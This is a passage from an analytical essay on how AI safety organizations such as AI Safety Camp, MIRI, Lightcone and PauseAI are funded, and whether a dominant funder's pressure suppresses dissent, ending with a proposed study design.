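Most of the camp's trouble came from elsewhere. The Long-Term Future Fund had given it $85,000 in 2021. After FTX went bankrupt, the organizers set aside $255,000, more than an edition cost, in case the estate demanded it back. In June 2023 they froze a year's pay for three staff. One left, and Ellen and Linsefors ran the ninth edition as volunteers. They had $99,000 left from SFF but could spend it only on participants' stipends.

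The Long-Term Future Fund turned the camp down for that edition. Habryka, who evaluated the application, wrote that he felt good about the fund's earlier grants but was unexcited by almost all the new projects and the people leading them. He considered funding only the teams he liked but decided there were too few. An evaluator who had handled the camp for both funds, probably also Habryka, told the organizers that he wasn't very interested in the stream about stopping AI either. Habryka was a critic of the dominant funder, so its influence probably doesn't explain his refusal.

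Ellen and Linsefors made their situation public in January 2024, and commenters argued about the funders' refusals. Thomas Kwa thought there was a better than 30% chance that the funders had a good reason. He pointed out that MATS had become more prestigious and that recent editions of the camp had produced few papers. He also doubted Ellen's judgment, because Ellen kept promoting another writer's argument about AI control that most readers had rejected. Linsefors answered that the camp's papers are a poor measure of its value because it mainly trains people, and that it takes people whom MATS overlooks or who can't leave a job to attend MATS. Marius Hobbhahn, a former participant, guessed that the camp cost about a fiftieth as much as MATS, and thought it was less useful but clearly worth the money.

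Some supporters objected to the stream on stopping AI rather than to the camp's quality. Peter Barnett, another former participant, worried that careless advocacy would make the whole field look uninformed, though he thought the camp was probably good on balance. A year later Austin Chen, who runs Manifund, gave a small amount but hesitated to give more, partly because he thought calls for a pause created polarization, which he disliked. Small donors also have strategic preferences, so a dissenter who asks them for money has to find the ones who agree.

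The organizers also applied to SFF for the tenth edition and received $30,000 in early awards but no main grant. According to Manifund's *11th edition of AI Safety Camp*, they were told that about 100 projects had swamped SFF and that money had become tighter after Open Philanthropy stopped funding the rationalist community. Good Ventures' withdrawal in 2024 therefore seems to have hurt a group it hadn't been funding, because the organizations it dropped turned to Tallinn.

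### Nine gifts out of 65

In their January 2024 appeal, *This might be the last AI Safety Camp*, Ellen and Linsefors (2024) wrote that the organizers had no savings left to work unpaid again. The organizers could collect money offered on Manifund only if the total reached $28,000. Five donors had offered $7,000, and Lucius Bushnaq, a former participant who works at the AI safety group Apollo Research, had given €5,000 privately. He wrote that without the camp there was a good chance he would never have entered the field.

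The appeal succeeded, and the camp has used Manifund for each edition since. Ellen's transaction record on the site lists every gift, so we can add up how much came from small donors, counting any gift under $5,000 as small.

| Edition | Gifts | Total | From gifts of $5,000 or more | From smaller gifts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10th | 35 | $68,463 | $45,000 (5 gifts) | $23,463 |
| 11th | 25 | $45,185 | $37,020 (3 gifts) | $8,165 |
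| 12th | 5 | $40,290 | $40,000 (1 gift) | $290 |

Nine of the 65 gifts brought in 79% of the money. For the eleventh edition, 17 small gifts added up to $7,980, about half of the $15,000 the organizers needed to receive anything. Then one gift of $12,020 brought the total to exactly $20,000, and another of $20,000 brought it to exactly $40,000, the sum the organizers had said they needed for a full edition. Whoever gave these two gifts evidently meant to fill the gap. For the twelfth edition, a single donor gave $40,000. Without that gift, the camp would have had $290 towards a minimum of $20,000.

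Some of the larger gifts may not have been the givers' own money, since Manifund also gives people other donors' money to spend on projects they choose.

At this scale, though, a patron doesn't have to be very rich, and the smaller a dissenting group stays, the more people can afford to fund it. The organizers put the basic cost of the twelfth edition at $126,000, so the $40,000 donor paid for almost a third of it. A well-paid engineer could give that much for a year or two.

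### What the organizers were paid

The camp survived partly because its organizers accepted little or no pay. In late 2023 they drew up two budgets for the tenth edition, both with pay of $7,000 a month per person. The cheap version came to $58,000, almost all of it to pay two people for four months, with no stipends and no support for teams once projects were running. The normal version came to $313,000, including pay for three people for six months and $185,000 in stipends.

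The edition they ran fell between the two and cost $189,000. Three organizers received $110,000 of that, about five months' pay each at the planned rate, and participants received $76,000 in stipends. Gifts on Manifund and from private donors came to about $76,000, equal to 40% of the cost, though some of that money went to back pay and later costs. SFF supplied at least another $30,000. Ellen reported in 2024 that the organizers had found the money for back pay and the tenth edition's salaries, but he didn't say where.

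For the eleventh edition, they offered to work for $30,500 each if they raised $40,000, or for $18,000 each on a reduced program if they raised only $15,000. Linsefors stopped organizing at that point. Chen wondered whether poor funding had driven her out and was in turn discouraging funders. Linsefors said she was just tired of running the same event.

Poor funding can also lower the quality of the work that funders judge. Ellen considered the third and fourth editions the worst. He was burned out during one, the pandemic forced the other online at short notice, and the organizers ran both on very little money.

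### A patron after all

In 2025 the camp got a wealthy backer. Tallinn's Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended $200,000, more than the tenth edition had cost, though $110,000 of it was only for matching other people's gifts. The three evaluators on SFF's freedom track made the entire recommendation, while the six on the main track and the three on the fairness track recommended nothing. Two of the freedom evaluators, Nell Watson and Zvi Mowshowitz, had already praised the camp in public, and Watson had run projects there. We don't know how they scored it, or whether Watson took part in the decision. Still, the result is a good example of SFF's process helping a group with a few enthusiastic admirers.

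The camp was lucky to get this in a crowded year. In *The Big Nonprofits Post 2025*, Mowshowitz (2025) recalled struggling to find worthy applicants in 2021, but by 2025 there were more good ones than the round could support.

Fundraising was slow even with the match. By January 2026 the camp had raised $20,000 of the $110,000 it needed to claim the full match. According to AI Safety Camp, that money came from three donors, two of whom gave a combined $15,000 specifically for projects on stopping or pausing AI. The $40,000 gift followed. At the time of AI Safety Camp's last appeal before the 31 March deadline, $50,000 of the match was still unclaimed. Manifund brought in only $290 more, so most of the rest probably lapsed.

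The camp's eleventh edition ran from January to April 2026. The organizers accepted 29 projects, ten of them about stopping or pausing AI, twice as many as the year before. Ellen, in *12th Edition of AI Safety Camp*, said they were also looking into helping start new projects, particularly on slowing down AI. The camp has survived without softening its dissent, but it is weak evidence for the argument from survival because, when it came closest to having no patron, between FTX's collapse and Tallinn's 2025 grant, it depended on unpaid work, leftover SFF money and a few people who could write five-figure checks.

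### AI Safety Support

A small group can fail without opposing anyone. AI Safety Support offered free health coaching, career conversations and a newsletter to people trying to enter the field. It was also a fiscal sponsor, an established charity that handles grants for projects that have no charity of their own. JJ Hepburn ran it and had worked on it with Linsefors. He had attended one edition of AI Safety Camp and helped organize the next. The group wasn't known for dissent, and users thanked Hepburn warmly when he announced an indefinite pause.

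One commenter said that, as far as they knew, lack of money was the whole reason. Hepburn said it was only part of the reason, because he was also burned out and wouldn't have wanted to lead the group through another round of fundraising even if someone had funded the next year. The two causes are hard to separate, because the group had run out of money while waiting for the Long-Term Future Fund to decide on its application.

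A few days after the announcement, Hepburn learned why the decision had taken so long. The fund was short of money, and it would already have rejected the group if the application had been below its usual standard. Weeks earlier, an individual who could have funded the group for a whole year had not done so, because they assumed that the fund had plenty of money and that the delay meant it had found a problem. If Hepburn had known the real reason, he could have told the donor.

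AI Safety Support closed even though nobody in this story disapproved of it. A dissenting group could easily close the same way, and its founder would have good reason to suspect the funder's disapproval. We can't infer from one closure how often small groups fail, but a small dissenting group's failure is weak evidence of pressure unless somebody can show what the funders were thinking.

### How much small donors can pay for

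In its best year, AI Safety Camp received 30 small gifts on Manifund, averaging about $780. The next year it received 22, averaging about $370. At those averages, funding the camp's tenth edition would have taken 240 to 510 small donors, and funding the Center for AI Policy would have taken 2,000 to 4,300 every year.

Former participants are the obvious donors, and the organizers asked them. About 380 people had taken part by early 2024. If each had given $500, they could have covered one edition, but many were students or had just started their careers.

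If another little-known group found 100 small donors, more than three times as many as the camp had in its best year, it would raise between $37,000 and $78,000, enough to pay one person a modest salary. A few gifts of $5,000 to $20,000 could bring the total to about $100,000, which seems a generous ceiling for a new group without a famous founder or publication. This is a rough estimate based on one organization that appealed mostly to insiders. MIRI and Lightcone have raised around $2 million from the public in a single campaign, but MIRI's donors gave more than $5,000 on average, so the money did not come mainly from small gifts.

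A protest group might do better, since it can appeal to people who worry about their jobs or their children and have never heard of AI safety as a field. PauseAI raises money through donations, merchandise and grants, and plans to make small grants to its own volunteers. Its published funding scenarios start at €200,000, about the cost of one AI Safety Camp edition. In 2026 it received several times that amount, $1.48 million, in grants from Tallinn and Moskovitz, so its size from then on is weak evidence of what small donors can sustain.

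Small sums can still matter a great deal at the start. According to Manifund's *Regranting in 2026*, $143,000 from four people in August 2023 launched Timaeus, a research group. Timaeus later merged with another organization, Resolution, and won a $160 million grant from Coefficient Giving, the funder's largest ever for AI safety. A dissenting group can get the same start, but without the dominant funder's approval it needs another funder to grow.

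### Customers and investors

An organization can also replace donors with customers, as Lightcone partly does by renting out its campus. This works for groups that have something to sell, such as event space, software, training or advice. It works poorly for AI Safety Camp, because its participants are newcomers, some of them in low-income countries, and it often pays them. It also works poorly for campaigning, because legislators don't pay to be lobbied, although PauseAI can sell T-shirts and MIRI has a bestselling book.

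Customers can exert pressure too. Most customers for AI safety testing are the companies that build the models, so a testing group risks losing business if it calls for those companies to stop. When the customers are other nonprofits, their money may come indirectly from the dominant funder, as with Lighthaven's bookings. After AI Safety Support closed, Hepburn started Ashgro, another fiscal sponsor, which now receives SFF money on the camp's behalf. Sponsors usually keep a percentage of the grants they handle, so their income falls when grants do.

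Venture capital looks like a more independent source of money, since most investors have no stake in arguments among AI safety donors. Shortly after the 2024 appeal, one reader, Roman Leventov, suggested a program to help people start for-profit safety projects, because investors' money comes from a different pool. Connor Leahy and two colleagues had already started such a project in 2022, when they founded Conjecture to work on AI alignment, and Leahy became a prominent opponent of the race to superintelligence. At least three former AI Safety Camp participants have worked there, according to Manifund.

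Conjecture's early backers included Patrick and John Collison, who founded the payments company Stripe, Nat Friedman, the former head of GitHub, and Sam Bankman-Fried, who was also one of the field's largest donors. Conjecture did have wealthy patrons, but they bought shares instead of making gifts. Selling shares widens the choice of patrons, because someone might invest in a company whose politics they would never donate to support. But investors expect a product, so this route is open to technical research that could become one, and hardly at all to lobbying, protest or public education. A company that campaigned to halt AI while selling AI tools would be asking investors to fund restrictions on its own market.

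### People who leave no record

People who dropped a dissenting plan, or took a job on an agenda the funder favored, do not appear in lists of dissenters. Surveys miss them too. Open Philanthropy surveyed people already doing promising work, and Arb Research surveyed former AI Safety Camp participants, so neither survey reached anyone who had given up beforehand.

A few first-person accounts come close. In 2023 Ellen sought funding on Manifund to coordinate lawsuits against AI companies over harm from their products. He wanted a funder who accepted his criticism that much of the field's earlier work had helped the companies grow. One possible donor thought his public attacks on the field would cause conflict and said they would much rather pay him to lead a protest march. Ellen's transaction record lists no gift to the project. We know about the idea only because he advertised it on a public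 site, which most people with an idea never do. Part of it survived as unpaid work at the next AI Safety Camp, in a project to help artists and writers bring legal cases.

Linsefors has described how she and Hepburn applied to the Long-Term Future Fund in 2021 for AI Safety Support. The fund agreed to pay his salary but not hers because, as she understood it, the committee didn't like her personally. The refusal had nothing to do with dissent. She accepted that this was the committee's decision to make, but it drove her out of AI safety entirely for a year. Years later she still couldn't bring herself to write grant applications, so at the camp she left them to Ellen, even though it was Ellen's opinions that put donors off.

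## The cases compared

People who drop a dissenting plan rarely leave a record, so a comparison has to start with organizations that dissented openly. MIRI has two rows in the table because its disagreement and its funding sources both changed around 2022.

| Organization | What it disagreed about | Dependence on the dominant funder | Other large money: before or after dissent? | Who paid instead | Outcome |
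|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI, 2016–2020 | Which research is useful | A quarter of its budget, rising to about 60% | Before: individual donors | Nobody had to | Larger grants |
| MIRI, from 2022 | Campaigning for a halt | Little after early 2022 | Before: crypto gifts of 2021 | Anonymous investor, Buterin | Operating; $10M from Moskovitz in 2026 |
| FLI | Public pressure for regulation and a pause | About 6.5% of income, 2016–2020 | Before: gift of 2021 | Buterin | Operating |
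| Lightcone | The funder's whole approach; whom to associate with | Share not public; support ended in 2024 | Both: Tallinn before, readers mostly after | Readers, Tallinn, event customers | Operating after nearly closing; Moskovitz returned in 2026 |
| Center for AI Policy | Lobbying at once for a strict law, citing extinction | No grant on record | Before, but it dried up in 2025 | Nobody | Closed in 2025 |
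| AI Safety Camp | Stopping AI; the funder's support for OpenAI | No grant on record | Both: SFF, with a gap between | SFF, a few five-figure donors, unpaid organizers | Operating |
| PauseAI | Protesting for a pause | No grant on record before 2026 | After: 2026 | Tallinn and Moskovitz | Operating |

Of the six organizations, only Lightcone lost existing funding because the donor no longer wanted to support it. MIRI's large grants ended without any known refusal, FLI had little grant money to lose, and the other three had none on record when they began to dissent. The outcomes for those five therefore can't show what happens to a group that the dominant funder drops.

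### Was the pressure weak?

The best evidence that funder pressure is weak is that Open Philanthropy's grants to MIRI grew while the two disagreed in public. MIRI also depended heavily on Open Philanthropy at the time. When MIRI announced a $7.7 million grant from Open Philanthropy in April 2020, its other new institutional grants totaled $400,000, and one of them was half the size it had expected. Only individual donors and reserves could have softened the loss of Open Philanthropy's money.

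MIRI had an unusual claim on Open Philanthropy's support. In 2016 Open Philanthropy wrote that informal conversations with MIRI had contributed to its decision to work on AI risk. Its advisers and decision-makers generally agreed that MIRI deserved some support for having described the problem of aligning AI with human values so early. In 2017 Open Philanthropy said that one excellent review wouldn't usually lead it to make a comparable grant to a lab, but that it gave this review more weight because of MIRI's history, shared values and distinctive perspective. A new organization with the same disagreement could have received an equally good review, but it would have lacked MIRI's history.

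Some of the funder's staff have encouraged the kind of dissent that MIRI later turned to. In *lukeprog's quick takes*, lukeprog, a member of Open Philanthropy's AI governance team, writes for himself and not on the team's behalf. Since 2010 he has thought that building superintelligence in circumstances like today's would probably kill everybody or leave people with almost no power, though he is more agnostic once he takes other people's opinions into account. He wants people who believe a version of this to argue it loudly and repeatedly, because he sees a lack of political will as the greatest barrier to reducing the risk. He also thinks public argument is a small part of the work, and most concrete progress comes from dozens of people working for years behind the scenes. Someone with his views could welcome a campaign and still rank it below other grants.

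Some people seemed to doubt that Open Philanthropy's staff and grantees often criticize AI companies, so lukeprog posted examples that a colleague had collected. He withdrew two of them because they came from journalists at a publication that Open Philanthropy hadn't funded. The list is also irrelevant here, because criticizing a company is different from criticizing the funder. In the same thread, Habryka agreed that Open Philanthropy was happy to work with its critics, but guessed that this was much less true of Good Ventures. He thought that publicly criticizing Moskovitz could well affect whether a grant went through. lukeprog replied to only a few of Habryka's points, but not to this one.

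Moskovitz's funding of Lightcone in 2026 is evidence against Habryka's guess. Two years earlier, Habryka had publicly told Moskovitz that his giving was quite bad for the world. Moskovitz still funded Lightcone through SFF and helped pay for Habryka's Lightcone Commons. This is better evidence of tolerance than the $10 million for MIRI, because Moskovitz had objected to the community around Lightcone and could easily have kept refusing.

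However, Lightcone had to last two years to benefit, and it nearly closed in that time even though it had loyal readers and a campus to rent out. For a group with neither, a two-year refusal has much the same effect as a permanent one.

### Did patrons protect the survivors?

All five survivors have received money from a patron. MIRI and FLI had several years' worth of funding before they escalated. Tallinn supported Lightcone before and after Good Ventures left, and in 2025 SFF recommended more for AI Safety Camp than a whole edition of the camp had cost. PauseAI's large grants came in 2026. The Center for AI Policy, which closed, got only a small part of its budget from Tallinn. We would expect this pattern if patrons shield dissenters from strong pressure.

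The comparison is uneven, though, because only one group had no patron covering most of its budget. That group's income also fell for reasons that may have been unrelated to the dominant funder, which had never supported it.

Two groups may have survived for a while without a patron. AI Safety Camp got by on leftover money, unpaid work and a few large gifts between the collapse of FTX and Tallinn's 2025 grant. PauseAI was running before its 2026 grants. If no single donor covered much of its budget until then, it would be the best evidence in the table that a dissenting group can survive without a patron, but the information about its early donors is too unclear to tell. Except possibly for PauseAI, none of these organizations kept paid staff for several years without a patron.

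The donors just below the level of a patron also partly overlap. Lucius Bushnaq gave €5,000 to save AI Safety Camp, and MIRI thanked him by name among its donors of roughly $5,000 or more. Dissenting organizations that appeal to the same donors are less secure than the number of donors suggests.

In the 2024 forum discussion, Moskovitz wrote that his apparent power over Open Philanthropy came from its lack of other donors for the unusual work, not from any formal control. He said he would be happy to leave its board. The same reasoning applies to an organization that depends on Open Philanthropy's recommendations.

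Moskovitz had also once suggested endowing an independent grantmaker, so that other people would decide where the money went. His team persuaded him that the public would still hold him responsible for every grant. Habryka, who had argued for an endowment for years, thought that by 2024 it was too late. Moskovitz said he might come back to the idea if the field couldn't attract several large funders. An endowment would have given dissenters a patron whose money didn't depend on the price of ether. He decided against it because of the same worry about responsibility that led him to drop Lightcone.

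### Did pressure act before anyone dissented?

In 2024, Moskovitz accepted Habryka's report of a chilling effect, which is the closest thing in the record to an admission of early pressure. But the report concerned Open Philanthropy's staff. For the effect to reach the organizations, staff would have to stop encouraging certain proposals, or founders would have to hear that such proposals were unwelcome and drop them.

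There are a few signs that it did spread. Ellen worded his criticism of the funder more carefully. An anonymous participant in the 2024 discussion, who claimed to know what Open Philanthropy had told its staff, wouldn't reveal sources for fear of losing that anonymity. People who work near a large funder may well be careful on a public forum out of ordinary discretion. Their caution could also be a sign of early pressure, and the two look alike from the outside.

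If early pressure is strong, dissent should increase when new money arrives. After SFF's 2025 grant to AI Safety Camp, the share of the camp's projects that aimed to stop or pause AI more than doubled. But this was one program, and the person who kept it going thinks AI can't be made safe. Applicants may also have become more worried for reasons unrelated to money.

The table does little to measure early pressure. Three of the six organizations (the Center for AI Policy, AI Safety Camp and PauseAI) began to dissent without a patron who could cover most of their costs. That would be a large share if only five groups without patrons disagreed with the funder, but a very small one if 90 did. The evidence that some people held back is fairly convincing, but it consists of a few people's accounts, so we can't use it to estimate what proportion did.

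### Other explanations

#### Patrons may choose well

If patrons pick the best organizations, survival is a sign of quality rather than protection. In some cases, the patrons' choices don't look much like expert judgments. The anonymous crypto investor gave MIRI $1.01 million in 2017, the year after Open Philanthropy's reviewers had found most of its work unimpressive. Buterin expected FLI to get far less for his tokens than it did, so his opinion of FLI explains only a small part of what it received. Only one of SFF's three evaluator groups recommended funding AI Safety Camp. The patrons may have been right each time, but they weren't following a shared standard.

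Poor work is a better explanation for the closure of the Center for AI Policy, whose former staff admitted serious mistakes. The eight donors that turned down Green-Lowe included MIRI, which is very unlikely to have objected to talk of extinction. But MIRI isn't mainly a grantmaker and was living on its reserves, so it may have wanted to keep its money.

#### Refusals may be honest

Most refusals are probably honest, but an honest refusal can still be a response to dissent. Green-Lowe reported that some donors said they no longer saw politics as an effective way to make AI safer. They may have been right, but they were judging strategy, which the center and the dominant funder also disagreed about. A better record of meetings and endorsements wouldn't have addressed that objection.

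One reader of his appeal suggested another motive. News coverage, including in Politico, had linked advocacy groups to their funders, which made federal policy work riskier for prominent donors. The reader didn't know whether this had influenced anyone. If it had, the donors were avoiding publicity, and a group that realized this would have learned to keep quiet.

Habryka argued in his exchange with lukeprog that a donor's preferences can also distort honest estimates. Open Philanthropy's staff need to stay in agreement with Good Ventures, and repeated disputes make that harder. He therefore expected the staff's estimates of a project's value to be least accurate on subjects where the couple behind Good Ventures have strong views connected with reputation. lukeprog didn't respond to this directly, but he said that his colleagues often disagree about which grants are good enough and have never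 decided by majority vote. Both may be right, since people can disagree about individual grants and still share a blind spot.

Organizations may also follow the funder because they trust it. In the 2024 discussion, one participant had heard from a few people who used Open Philanthropy's budget allocation as a guide to spending their own time and money. No one in that account was afraid of losing a grant. This deference is an effect of the funder's known preferences, so it counts as pressure under the broad definition used here, but protecting critics from retaliation would not reduce it.

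#### The funder may have changed its mind

In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". By then, slowing AI down had a good deal of support inside the companies, so a donor who funded a campaign against the AI race was no longer backing a group with few allies. Moskovitz said in November that the companies should stop racing. His grants to groups that want a pause or a halt may therefore show that he had come to agree with them, rather than that he tolerates disagreement.

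MIRI received its $10 million shortly after January, so the letter can't have prompted it, although the people Moskovitz talks to may already have been changing their minds. His $480,000 for PauseAI fits the explanation better, because SFF planned to announce that round's results between September and November. The grant to Lightcone fits it badly, because he had objected to Lightcone's community, not its view of AI.

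The disagreement may also have been narrower than it looked. lukeprog described his pessimism about superintelligence before Moskovitz gave MIRI the money. If other staff felt the same, the funder and MIRI differed mainly over how confident anyone can be and how bluntly to say it. We could then learn little from MIRI's case about groups that disagree with the funder more fundamentally.

### How much six cases can show

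In the invented example from earlier, dissenters survived 82% of the time if pressure was weak, 32% if patrons shielded some of them from strong pressure, and 87% if pressure acted early. If the six organizations were a random sample of dissenters, we could use these rates to calculate the probability that five of the six would survive in each case, and how likely each case should then seem to someone who had started out considering all three equally likely.

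The six groups are not a random sample. MIRI and FLI are easy to study because they are still publishing. We know so much about the Center for AI Policy largely because Green-Lowe, while trying to save it, began a planned six-part series about its work and funding. Most failing groups don't publish accounts like this. The lower half of the table therefore assumes that a survivor is ten times as likely as a closed group to appear on a list like this one.

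| | Weak pressure | Patron shield | Early pressure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random sample: chance of five survivors in six | 40% | 1% | 39% |
| Random sample: resulting belief | 50% | 2% | 49% |
| Survivors ten times as visible: chance of five in six | 12% | 40% | 8% |
| Survivors ten times as visible: resulting belief | 20% | 66% | 14% |

If the six cases were a random sample, they would almost rule out the patron shield. If survivors are ten times as visible as organizations that didn't survive, the same cases make the patron shield the most likely explanation. The factor of ten is a guess, and nobody has measured the real one, so the outcomes of a few well-known cases can't settle which hypothesis is right.

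The cases are more useful for refuting sweeping claims, because one counterexample is enough, however the cases were selected. Lightcone's 2026 grant refutes the claim that Moskovitz never funds a public critic, and the $10 million for MIRI refutes the claim that his stake in Anthropic stops him from funding a campaign to halt AI.

### A better study

A better study would start with everyone who applied to a past grant round, including those who got nothing. SFF's 2021 applicants would be a good choice because five years have passed. Researchers should read each application without knowing what happened to the group, since that knowledge might tempt them to call a failed group "extreme". They would record what the group planned to do, how far this departed from the dominant funder's strategy at the time, and what other income the group had. They would then check, for each year since, whether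 the group still existed, how much it spent, and whether it still held its original position.

Researchers could use SFF evaluators' scores to help account for quality, by comparing dissenters with other applicants that scored about as well. They could also compare groups that narrowly missed a grant with groups that narrowly got one. If those that missed out closed much more often, the money itself was probably keeping organizations alive. The scores wouldn't be a neutral measure, because Tallinn has a say in who gets considered and many evaluators come from the same community.

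The study would need to be large. Suppose that 70% of ordinary applicants last five years and only 50% of dissenters do. Researchers would need about 90 applicants in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance threshold. In 2026 SFF's evaluators faced more than 200 applications. If one in ten came from a dissenter, a round of that size would include about 20 dissenters, so the study would have to combine four or five rounds.

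Deciding which organizations count as dissenters would take care. In the forum thread *Has your organisation lost funding due to the Good Ventures*, one participant gave an OpenAI language model a spreadsheet of Open Philanthropy's 2024 grants and asked it a question about the grants. Sorting hundreds of grants this way takes little effort, but people would need to check the results. In the same thread, a Norwegian think tank came up as an example of right-of-center work, and a participant objected that the term means something completely different in the United States.

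Researchers would need to take similar care with matching grants, because they couldn't assume that a matching offer had attracted the donations it matched. *My 2025 donations (so far)* describes a gift that SFF matched, but the donor didn't know about the match when making it.

Only part of the necessary data is public:

| Data | Is it public? |
|---|---|
| Grants awarded | Mostly. SFF and Coefficient Giving publish lists, but Longview names few of its grantees |
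| Applicants that got nothing | On Manifund, yes. SFF and Coefficient Giving don't publish them |
| Plans at the time of applying | On Manifund, yes. Elsewhere, researchers would have to rely on old websites |
| Other income | US tax filings give yearly totals, usually without donors' names |
| Evaluators' scores | No |
| Plans that people dropped | No |

Researchers could find plenty of data on awarded grants. Longterm Wiki alone lists more than 2,600 from Coefficient Giving. But Coefficient Giving finds most of its grants through its own research rather than applications, so even its private files wouldn't contain a full list of the groups that wanted its money. Manifund publishes its proposals whether or not anyone funds them, so researchers could start a small version of the study there without asking permission. However, its projects are mostly small, and it has been running only since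 2023.

A list of applicants also leaves out people who never applied, and early pressure would have most of its effect on them. To reach them, researchers could ask everyone who finishes a training program such as MATS or AI Safety Camp what projects they are considering, then ask again every year which ones they dropped and why. The answers would have to be confidential, and neither the dominant funder nor Tallinn should pay for the study or see individual replies. Lightcone Commons could start collecting data on people who do apply, because it plans frequent rounds and could ask on its application form for permission to show researchers their proposals and scores.
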